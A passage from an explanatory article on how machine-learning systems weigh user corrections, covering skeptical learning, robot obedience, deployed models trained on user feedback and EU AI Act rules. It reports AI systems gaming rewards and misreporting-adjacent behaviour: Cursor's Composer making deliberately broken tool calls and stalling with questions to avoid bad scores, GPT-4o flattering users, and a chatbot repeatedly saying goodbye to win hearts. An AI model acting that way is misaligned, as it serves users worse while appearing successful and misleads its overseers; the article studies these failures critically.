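where δ is the gap between the model's scores for its own label and for the user's, σ is its uncertainty about the case, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model always predicts the label with the highest score, so δ is never negative and the probability never falls below one half. Even a model that knows nothing about a case will challenge half of the disagreements.

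In simulations with six classes and labels that were wrong 10% or 40% of the time, the old method did about 5% better than the new one when labels were mostly right and examples arrived in random order. Otherwise it either asked about almost everything or grew overconfident and stopped asking. It did worst when the classes arrived one after another, because it became confident after seeing mostly one class. On the students' data, the old method stopped improving after about 70 rounds, while the new one kept improving until about round 200 and made only around 15 challenges.

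Later work uses a simpler measure of suspicion, which Teso and Vergari (2022), in *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs*, define as

S(x) = max<sub>y</sub> p(y | x) − p(ỹ | x)

The score is the model's top probability minus the probability it gives the user's label, ỹ. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, a user who chooses the second class gets a score of 0.05, and one who chooses the third gets 0.30. The system challenges the user when the score reaches a set threshold.

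This formula no longer includes the user's track record. If the filter is 90% sure that a message is junk, a correction to "genuine" scores 0.80 whoever makes it. By the odds calculation, a correction from a user who is right 95% of the time should lower the probability of junk to 32%, making the user's label the more likely one. The margin measures how strongly a correction contradicts the model's prediction, but trust by track record also depends on how often the user is right.

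### Challenging real people

*Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues, 2025) finally tested skeptical learning on people who could respond when the system challenged their answers. Of the 77 students who installed the app, 58 supplied sensor data and answers. For the first week, the app asked every half hour where they were and accepted the replies without challenge. For the next two weeks, it kept asking, and at seven each evening it sent all of that day's challenges together to avoid interrupting the students. In the fourth week, the students only marked which of the day's predictions were wrong.

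On most days, the students left more than half of the challenges unanswered. They accepted the model's label in 25% of the challenges they did answer. When they rejected it, they kept their first answer 80% of the time and otherwise gave a new one. The skeptical system and a version that never challenged anyone had practically the same F1 scores.

Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that these students made few mistakes because the study was short and had only one kind of question. Missing sensor data also weakened the models, and some students may have rejected the model's labels out of annoyance at being contradicted. The researchers also treated the students' own labels as correct when scoring the two systems, so a model that rightly challenged a student's first answer was marked wrong if she insisted on it.

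The result is still a setback for the method. Its best evidence came from a simulated user who always answered and told the truth, and real users did neither reliably. The results for the models were more encouraging. In the final week, participants rated 76% of predictions as correct on average, though they may not have bothered to mark every mistake.

An operator who relies on challenges can also lose the goodwill of the people who answer them. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* found in experiments that giving feedback on questions with a correct answer made people trust the system less and think it less accurate, even when it had improved. Telling people that their feedback looks wrong is unlikely to help.

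A challenge may be easier to accept if it comes with a reason. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, show the user an earlier example that supports the model's suspicion, and let her relabel either example or both. This can also correct mistakes that the system accepted in its early, trusting phase, which would otherwise stay in the training data for good and can make the model trust similar mistakes later. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, propose letting the user reply with a reason, such as an important feature that differs between the new case and the old one. The system would then have to take that feature into account when it learns from the case.

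### Sources with no history

A new user has no track record, so the operator has to start with a guess. For example, the operator could treat each newcomer as if she had already made ten corrections, eight of them right, for an estimated reliability of 80%. If five of her first ten actual corrections are right, the estimate falls to 13 out of 20, or 65%. The operator needs to check a fair number of her corrections before her record is a useful guide to her reliability, and most people will never make that many.

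A saboteur whose record falls below the starting figure for new sources can return to that figure by opening a new account. A patient saboteur can also build a good record on easy cases and then give false feedback on the case that matters. Keeping separate records for different kinds of case makes this harder, but leaves even less evidence in each record.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, tried to do without records of the source altogether. They consider a learner that can never observe whether its feedback is reliable, and whose own actions affect what feedback it gets next. Their answer is a loop with three parts:

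- A monitor tracks how steadily the model is learning, for example how much its choices and its uncertainty fluctuate.
- A trust estimator turns these signals into a weight w between 0 and 1, which changes more slowly than the model does.
- A regulator multiplies each update by w, so doubtful feedback has less effect but the system never discards it for good.

They tested this on a simulated running robot that learned from a reward signal, a score that reinforcement learning uses to make some actions more likely. When they randomly corrupted 30% of the rewards, the loop raised the average score from 805 to 854. That gain is small next to the variation between runs, but the worst run improved from 383 to 634. When the corruption affected only certain states of the robot, the loop raised the average from 1,054 to 1,914. Trust fell while the rewards were misleading and recovered afterwards,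 and it stayed fairly high when the rewards were noisy but not biased.

In the paper's other experiment, the researchers tested whether early mistakes have lasting effects. They trained a digit classifier with some labels deliberately wrong for the first 30% of training, then with correct labels. Its accuracy recovered to about 98%, but the uncertainty of its predictions, which had dropped during the phase with false labels, never rose again. The researchers take this as a sign that the false labels left a lasting distortion. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that is right 98% of the time should be confident.

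No people gave corrections in these experiments, and the researchers don't claim that the method would work against an adversary who adapts to it. The method is also limited for human feedback because a true correction that overturns something the model has firmly learned can disrupt its learning just as a false one does, at least at first.

### When a system does worse by overruling people

All of these methods rely on the model's picture of the case, and most of them on its picture of the person too. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens when that picture is wrong. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action. She knows what she wants, but she makes mistakes, and the probability that she orders action a is proportional to

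e<sup>Q(a)/β</sup>

where Q(a) is the action's value to her and β measures how error-prone she is. The robot doesn't know her preferences. It estimates them from her orders so far, and then either obeys or does what it thinks she would prefer.

The basic case for trusting a source by its track record is that the best such robot, if its assumptions are correct, never does worse on average than one that always obeys the person, and does better if she ever makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by overruling her, although it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

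The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Her orders then look like mistakes, so the robot disobeys more often than it should, and in simulations it could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed. A wrong value of β did no harm with one common method of estimating preferences, but it did with the method that is best in theory. So for some systems, misjudging how often a person errs may matter less than leaving out something she cares about.

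The same thing could happen to the spam filter. Suppose a user keeps messages from members of her choir, and the filter has no feature that identifies them. Her corrections look arbitrary, so a system that scores them against its own predictions gives her a poor record and begins to ignore her. The filter's stated confidence of 90% was never accurate for these messages, but the odds calculation treats it as accurate and so lowers the system's trust in the one person who could correct the error.

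Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one would be the best choice under some set of preferences it can represent. If too many orders fail the test, the robot's model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. The opening period of obedience resembles the credulous stance in development, but it ends when there is evidence that the robot's model fits the person.

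They conclude that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience until then. Their proofs and simulations concern one cooperative person who knows what she wants, so they are of little help in deciding how to treat a crowd of strangers.

### Doubting users and doubting those in charge

The introduction to the same paper uses an example to separate two kinds of doubt. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. The owner may be no better at driving in snow than the car is, but her order counts for more than the child's because she is responsible for the car and gave the order deliberately.

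When an anonymous user marks a message as genuine, she is making a factual claim, and the odds calculation is a sensible way to weigh her claim against the filter's estimate. The operator decides how much to doubt her and can reconsider if she complains. A correction from the people responsible for the system may instead be a decision. If the company decides that newsletters now count as junk, the filter's 99% confidence that a newsletter is genuine is not evidence against the new policy.

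The people in charge can also get facts wrong, so their corrections should be checked by other people and by tests on separate data, not by the confidence of the model they are trying to correct. Relying on that confidence would make a model harder to repair the more overconfident it was. By the odds calculation, a faulty filter that is 99.9% sure would still keep its answer after four developers, each right 80% of the time, had independently marked that answer wrong.

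An operator can weight each user's corrections by that user's track record, while the people responsible for the system keep the power to change those weights, overrule any result and restore an earlier version. The system then needs a reliable way to identify these people, because a saboteur who impersonated one of them would gain the same powers.

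## What happened when deployed systems learned from their users

An operator who can restore an earlier version of a model can risk letting it learn from its users. Several companies have done this and published the results. The results call for some caution because the companies were reporting on their own products, but no laboratory study comes as close to the conditions of real deployment.

### What tests before release leave out

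Scepticism towards users makes most sense if the developer has found the model's important faults before release, which is hard to do without real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains this problem for Composer, a model from the software company Cursor that writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions. A training environment can closely reproduce the programmer's computer, but the programmer's behaviour is much harder to simulate.

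Developers often have a language model play the user instead of a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people, all playing customers of an airline or a shop, in 165 tasks. On an index of resemblance to human users from 0 to 100, the best model scored 76.0. Separate groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7.

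The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once and rarely pushed back when the customer-service agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. They also rated the agent too highly, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users, so this problem may not disappear as models improve. The human participants were also acting out assigned errands, so real customers may differ from the simulations even more.

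Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A developer who relied on them could unknowingly release a model that served these speakers badly.

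Ordinary benchmarks have a similar weakness. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public coding benchmarks with tasks from the company's engineers' working sessions. The engineers described a typical task in 390 characters, while the public benchmarks used between 1,185 and 3,055. Yet the typical engineer's task required changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for the benchmark tasks.

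Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed system should never stop learning if it still receives a useful score for its actions. Users' tastes shift, partly because of what the system has shown them. Conditions and the operator's aims also change, and situations arise that were not in the training data. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using an algorithm that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and Lyft's annual revenue rose by more than $30 million.

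Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems whose reward signal the operator can trust. They count click-through rates and accepted suggestions as reliable, but a sceptic would dispute that. Examining what models have learned from such signals would settle the dispute.

### How trust becomes a number

In a rule base, a correction is accepted, trimmed or refused. A developer who trains a language model by reinforcement learning instead sets how hard users' reactions pull on the model. Several reward signals score the model's answers, for example on whether they are correct, helpful or safe, and on whether users like them. The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum:

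r = w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + …

A second number limits how far the new model may move from the earlier one. The developer subtracts a penalty, which is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If π is the earlier model, training looks for the new model q that maximises

(average reward under q) − β × KL(q ‖ π)

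The best possible q has an exact form. For each answer y,

new probability of y = π(y) × e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Call the distribution in this formula π\*. The quantity that training maximises can then be rewritten as

β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ π\*)

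The first term does not depend on q. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when q is π\*, so π\* is the single best choice. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) finds the same formula in statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the earlier model gives a certain answer 20% of the time, and the answer scores 1 point more than every alternative. The answer's odds start at 0.25, and training multiplies them by e<sup>1/β</sup>. If β is 1, the odds become 0.25 × 2.72 ≈ 0.68, and the probability rises to about 40%. If β is 0.25, the odds become 0.25 × 54.6 ≈ 13.6, and the probability rises to about 93%.

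This formula resembles the odds calculation for trust by track record, where the multiplier reflects how often a person has been right. But here the developer chooses β and the weights, usually by trying several values, and nothing in the formula ties them to anyone's reliability.

The weights and β also have different effects. Suppose the answer at 20% is flattering. Users' ratings favour it by 2 points, while the main reward signal, with a weight of 1, counts 1 point against it.

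| Weight on users' ratings | Net advantage of flattery | Probability if β = 1 | Probability if β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.75 | +0.5 | 29% | 65% |
| 1 | +1 | 40% | 93% |

The weight determines whether flattery becomes more or less common, and the size of the change depends on β. When β is small, a modest increase from a weight that leaves flattery unchanged can make the model flatter people most of the time.

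The penalty also limits drift in a single round of training better than drift over many rounds. If the developer trains again with the same reward and measures the penalty from the latest version, the odds of the answer that started at 20% grow by the same factor each time. With β at 1, its probability reaches 40% after one round, 65% after two, 83% after three and 93% after four. Four rounds with this penalty have the same effect as one round with a penalty a quarter as strong, so a company that updates its model several times a day can't rely on this penalty alone to keep the model close to where it started.

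Real training only approaches the ideal result, and developers have to estimate the penalty from samples. Cursor warns that a popular estimate becomes extremely noisy when the two models differ a lot, which is when developers need it most, so it uses a simpler estimate.

### Rewarding a model for work that people keep

Cursor began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If she would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

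0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so reactions are plentiful. The training method requires reactions to the current version of the model, and Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

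Cursor then applied the method to Composer, which carries out whole tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, Composer 1.5's code stayed in place 2.28% more often after this training. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

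The gains are small, but they come from people doing real work. In training, Composer also learned two ways to game its reward, scoring well without doing what the developers wanted.

- Composer uses tools, for example to read a file. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not earn a bad score. Cursor began counting broken calls as failures.
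- Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

Both tricks relied on a score of zero. Tab also scores zero when it shows nothing, which improved Tab by encouraging restraint, because a programmer loses little when a doubtful suggestion doesn't appear. In Composer, the same score can encourage evasion, and someone who has asked it to fix a fault does lose something if it keeps asking questions.

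Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with gaming the reward when real people are using it. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users notice that their work isn't done, and each trick then reveals a fault in the reward. This argument is partly convincing. Cursor found and fixed both tricks, but it found the second by watching a number that was not part of the reward.

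*AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests searches to shoppers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and learns every day from what they click. In a ten-day A/B test, daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate. Because the model was trained to get clicks, this result shows that the training worked, but not that shoppers found better things to buy. In a separate thirty-day test, the complete system increased orders by 10.31%, but that figure also includes the effects of the system's other new features.

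### Rewarding a model for being liked

Chatbot users rarely give a signal as definite as keeping a piece of code. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve Meta's chatbot using "love reactions", the hearts that people can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. This correlation doesn't show that getting more hearts would make anyone stay.

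They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and a penalty for departing from the original model. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
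|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means 128 hearts for every 100,000 messages instead of 100. The confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to almost 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

The word "bye" spread because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model learned to favour farewells, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who hadn't finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful in tone. Hearts increased most in role-play,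 relationship support and companionship.

Han and colleagues summarise this as a rise in love reactions with helpfulness and safety maintained, but their figures are less favourable. Safety scores fell somewhat for both versions, and a 16% drop in helpfulness is a large loss for a gain of 28 hearts per 100,000 messages. The lower weight gave a more reasonable trade-off. Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward probably did little to restrain the chatbot on the prompts where it was rewarded for hearts. The researchers suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, which would remove the reward for a needless goodbye.

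OpenAI made a similar change to a far more widely used system. On Thursday, 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

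The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. That fits the worked example, in which raising the weight on ratings makes the flattering answer win. But OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal or blame the ratings alone, so other developers can't work out from the incident how much weight is too much.

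Before OpenAI released the update, the standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured flattery, so they had no test results to support their concern. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

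The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured users' approval, which training had already rewarded. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore do well on the test because of that fault. The expert testers were judging the model by something other than approval, so a few vague doubts from them deserved more weight than the reactions of a larger group.

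Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and thought that fully solving the problem would require deeper changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI first gave a narrower explanation, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

### Learning from what users ask

Another team at Meta found a way to learn from users' conversations without training directly on their approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested each of eight new versions on users for a week. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4% in how much active users did with them.

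The team took prompts from users' recent conversations, but the main reward came from trained annotators who compared possible replies. In an A/B test, using recent prompts instead of ones from earlier versions increased usage by 10.6%. Users' conversations also exposed faults that the developers could fix directly. For example, the model had often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. New training data cut this failure from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult set of test cases.

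The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. These predictions largely agreed with the annotators about which versions were better. Even so, Nie and colleagues concluded that they were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- People often give no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question, but give one to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
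- They often give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when thanks and good wishes are common, so it favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so the predictor can score well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
- The prediction depends too heavily on how satisfied the user already was before the latest reply.

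The system writes several replies to a prompt, and the reward models score them. Predicted reactions serve as additional scores for ranking the replies. The best reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough.

Ranking changes a model's answers less than direct training does, because the model has to produce an answer before anyone can select it. Suppose the system writes four replies, each with a 20% chance of being flattering. The chance that at least one is flattering is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59%, and ranking can't choose flattery more often than that, however strongly users prefer it. Direct training with a small β raised the probability of the same answer to 93%. But the limit on ranking applies only to a single round. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four replies, but they repeated this over thousands of training steps, and their chatbot still learned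 to say goodbye.

People used V12, one version of the characters, 2.9% less than its predecessor, even though the reward model scored V12's replies higher 70.7% of the time on users' conversations. On internal conversations, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They began keeping this rate below 65%, ideally around 60%, and treating an unusually high rate as a reason to look for a fault.

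V12's main reward came from annotators' choices, so it shows that a model can overfit to careful judgements as well as to user ratings. The project measured success by engagement, which is what Meta wanted to increase, but people spending more time talking to an artificial character doesn't show that the conversations are good for them.

### What differed between the cases

| System | Signal from users | When it comes | What else shaped training | Check on the new version |
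|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Responses to its work | Usually within an hour | Changes to the reward after monitoring | Tests for any significant decline |
| Meta's chatbot | Hearts | During the conversation, on 0.1% of messages | Fixed weights on helpfulness and safety | A/B test |
| Meta's characters | Thumbs-up and continued conversation, for ranking | Within minutes | Annotators' preferences as the main reward | Offline tests, then a week-long A/B test |
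| GPT-4o | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | During the conversation | A main reward that the update weakened | Offline tests, expert testers and an A/B test |

The kind of feedback a system learns from seems to matter most. A programmer's decision to keep a piece of code is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because she will have to use the code and has often run it first. A thumbs-up takes little effort and comes before she has acted on the answer. Keeping code is still imperfect evidence, since she may not have read all of it, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for months.

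Approval is also the more dangerous of the two kinds of signal, because gaming it looks like success. The figures that OpenAI was watching looked good as GPT-4o became more flattering, whereas Cursor could see the number of edits falling when Composer gamed its reward by doing less work.

If the operator waits, users have time to find out whether an answer was any good. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on tasks lasting hours, because users will judge a finished result. But it also becomes harder to tell which step deserved credit or blame. In its account of a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that one task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that a single score at the end gives little information about where something went wrong. Cursor added written feedback aimed at particular steps.

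Even within one conversation, when a score arrives can distort what the model learns. Meta's chatbot asked too few questions because users gave hearts at the end. Composer asked too many because it wasn't penalized for them. Users hadn't said how many questions they wanted in either case.

The other rewards matter too. The experiment with hearts is the only one of these cases that varied a reward's weight while holding the rest of the training constant. As the weight rose, approval steadily increased and helpfulness steadily fell. The rest of the comparison is less certain because the products, users and training methods all differed. People who use a coding tool at work might rate a chatbot as carelessly as everyone else.

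### Credulous in training, sceptical at release

Rago and Martinez assign one stance to a deployed system, but these companies were running two models at once. People used the released version while developers trained its successor on those users' feedback. While the successor is in development, developers can give feedback a large weight and a small penalty, and discard the result if it is bad. They can be credulous in training and still refuse to release a model until it passes tests that don't rely on the same feedback.

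A release check of this kind resembles screened revision, where the tests serve as the protected core. It is crude because it accepts or rejects a whole batch of feedback at once. If one bad behavior blocks a release, it also delays thousands of good corrections until the developer finds the cause.

Tests of an updated model have to measure something that training did not reward. Han and colleagues found that their prediction of how often users would react with a heart had a correlation of 0.95 with users' actual reactions across ten versions of a model. They suggest using the prediction to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. But none of those ten versions had been trained directly to win hearts. Once a developer trains on the prediction, a high score may only mean that the model has learned to attract hearts by saying goodbye.

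After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release checks. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. It planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. OpenAI continued to learn from users' ratings, and said that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

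The more often a company releases new versions, the more harmful ones it can expect its tests to miss. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If one new version in a hundred is harmful and the tests catch 80% of the harmful ones, a company releasing at that rate would expect one harmful release in a hundred years. A company that released a version every five hours would expect three or four a year. Each would probably be a smaller change, and the company could replace it within hours, but users would still encounter more harmful versions.

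A model can also pass every test and still get much worse over a few hundred versions, if each test allows a new version to be very slightly worse than the last. The developer can guard against this by comparing each candidate with a fixed version from months ago as well as with the one just before it.

Behdin and colleagues respond to safety concerns by arguing that a frozen model isn't safe either, because the world changes around it. They advise operators to keep testing after release and to have a fallback ready in case the model behaves unexpectedly. Their argument is a good reason to keep updating a model, but it doesn't show that the model should update itself without a person approving each version. They accept that periodic retraining is also a form of learning, and object mainly that people must decide when and how to do it.

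A fallback can fail if the fault has already spread to later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the faulty reward came from the company, not users. OpenAI had rewarded its models for a playful style when users chose a personality called "Nerdy", and the reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. "Nerdy" accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The metaphors also spread to responses without that personality, and some of the models' answers containing them ended up in later training data.

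Users helped to uncover this when they complained, after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, that the model was too familiar. Their complaints led to a check of its verbal habits, which found that mentions of goblins had risen by 175%. A developer can investigate a written complaint without changing the model, so taking it seriously carries little risk. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. That model mentioned goblins even more often, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, telling the model not to mention them.

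## Legal consequences of changing a deployed model

OpenAI needed no regulator's permission to release its flattering version of GPT-4o, or to withdraw it a few days later. A company that sells a model for reading X-rays may need permission to change it, because the law may treat the changed model as a new product. The company may therefore hesitate to make a correction even when it knows the correction is right.

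Rago and Martinez give legal issues as one reason for scepticism after deployment, but they don't name a law. They suggest that the law may restrict changes to information users have already seen. This is hard to support from the EU's AI Act or its product liability rules, neither of which prohibits changing an explanation merely because somebody has read it. Their concern about changing a commercial model is justified for some products, but the same laws allow changes a company planned in advance and can hold it responsible for leaving a dangerous fault in place.

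The law mostly applies to the system people use, not to a description of it like Rago and Martinez's, so the main legal question arises when the company retrains the model. Until then, the company can collect and check corrections without modifying the product.

### When a changed model counts as new

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are regulated products that need an independent assessment, such as many medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others serve purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. An ordinary spam filter is in neither group. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, to check it against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

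A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements it was assessed against or alters its intended purpose. The provider must then have the system assessed again. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

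Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows how hard it can be to apply this definition. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If it starts using the system to judge existing employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are less clear:

- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies.
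- It regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift accuracy between demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights through the settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, which significantly affects accuracy.

The second of these is closest to learning from feedback. Whether it counts depends partly on how much accuracy changes and on what the vendor wrote in the first assessment. Schnurr also lists further training on new human feedback among the technical changes that may alter a system's risks.

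As a rule of thumb, older EU guidance on product safety treats a change as substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and calls for new protective measures. By that test, an update that only makes a model more accurate would usually not count as substantial. But the company has to check accuracy for each group of people, not just on average. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

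### Planning to learn

A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the first one. Under the AI Act's *Recital 128*, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that continues to learn after release are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The system's technical documentation must also describe these planned changes.

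The exemption covers only the planned changes. A provider might plan to retrain a model every month on confirmed corrections and set limits on how far its error rates may move. An update that breaks those limits is not exempt. A promise that the model will "improve with use" would be too vague for an assessor to check.

Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment. A broad plan takes more work to justify at the start than a narrow one, but it leaves room for later updates. A company with a narrow plan is more likely to refuse good corrections because they fall outside it.

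For systems that keep learning, Article 15 of the Act also requires developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. One such loop is the double counting that occurs when a model learns from a radiologist's agreement with an answer she has already seen. The article also requires protection, where appropriate, against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data. An operator that trained a high-risk model on anonymous corrections without checking them could violate both requirements, even if it had planned every update.

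After release, the provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. If the provider has reason to think the system no longer meets the requirements, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. A provider may therefore refuse to train on users' complaints, but it can't ignore any evidence they contain about the system's safety.

These rules do not settle how to treat many small changes that add up. Each update might be too small to count as substantial, while the fiftieth version is very different from the one that passed the assessment. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of the accumulated changes, and recommends leaving routine updates out of the regime so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including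 Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that leniency. Periodic review seems a sensible condition for it, because it would let regulators detect accumulated changes, as developers can by comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that an A/B test of a new version on users of an existing service could count either as research on that version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a provider of a high-risk system might need a new assessment before it could test whether the update works well.

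### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the Act as partly applicable, with full effect due in 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July and postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products such as medical devices.

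The regulation also favours leaving models already on the market unchanged. If a company sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design remains unchanged. A significant design change brings the system under the full rules.

Suppose two companies sell identical hiring tools, one starting in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The second company must comply with the rules from the start, while the first can keep selling its tool for years without complying, provided it doesn't change the design significantly. If the first company's tool turns out to be unfair to older applicants, and fixing it requires a significant change, the repaired tool will have to comply.

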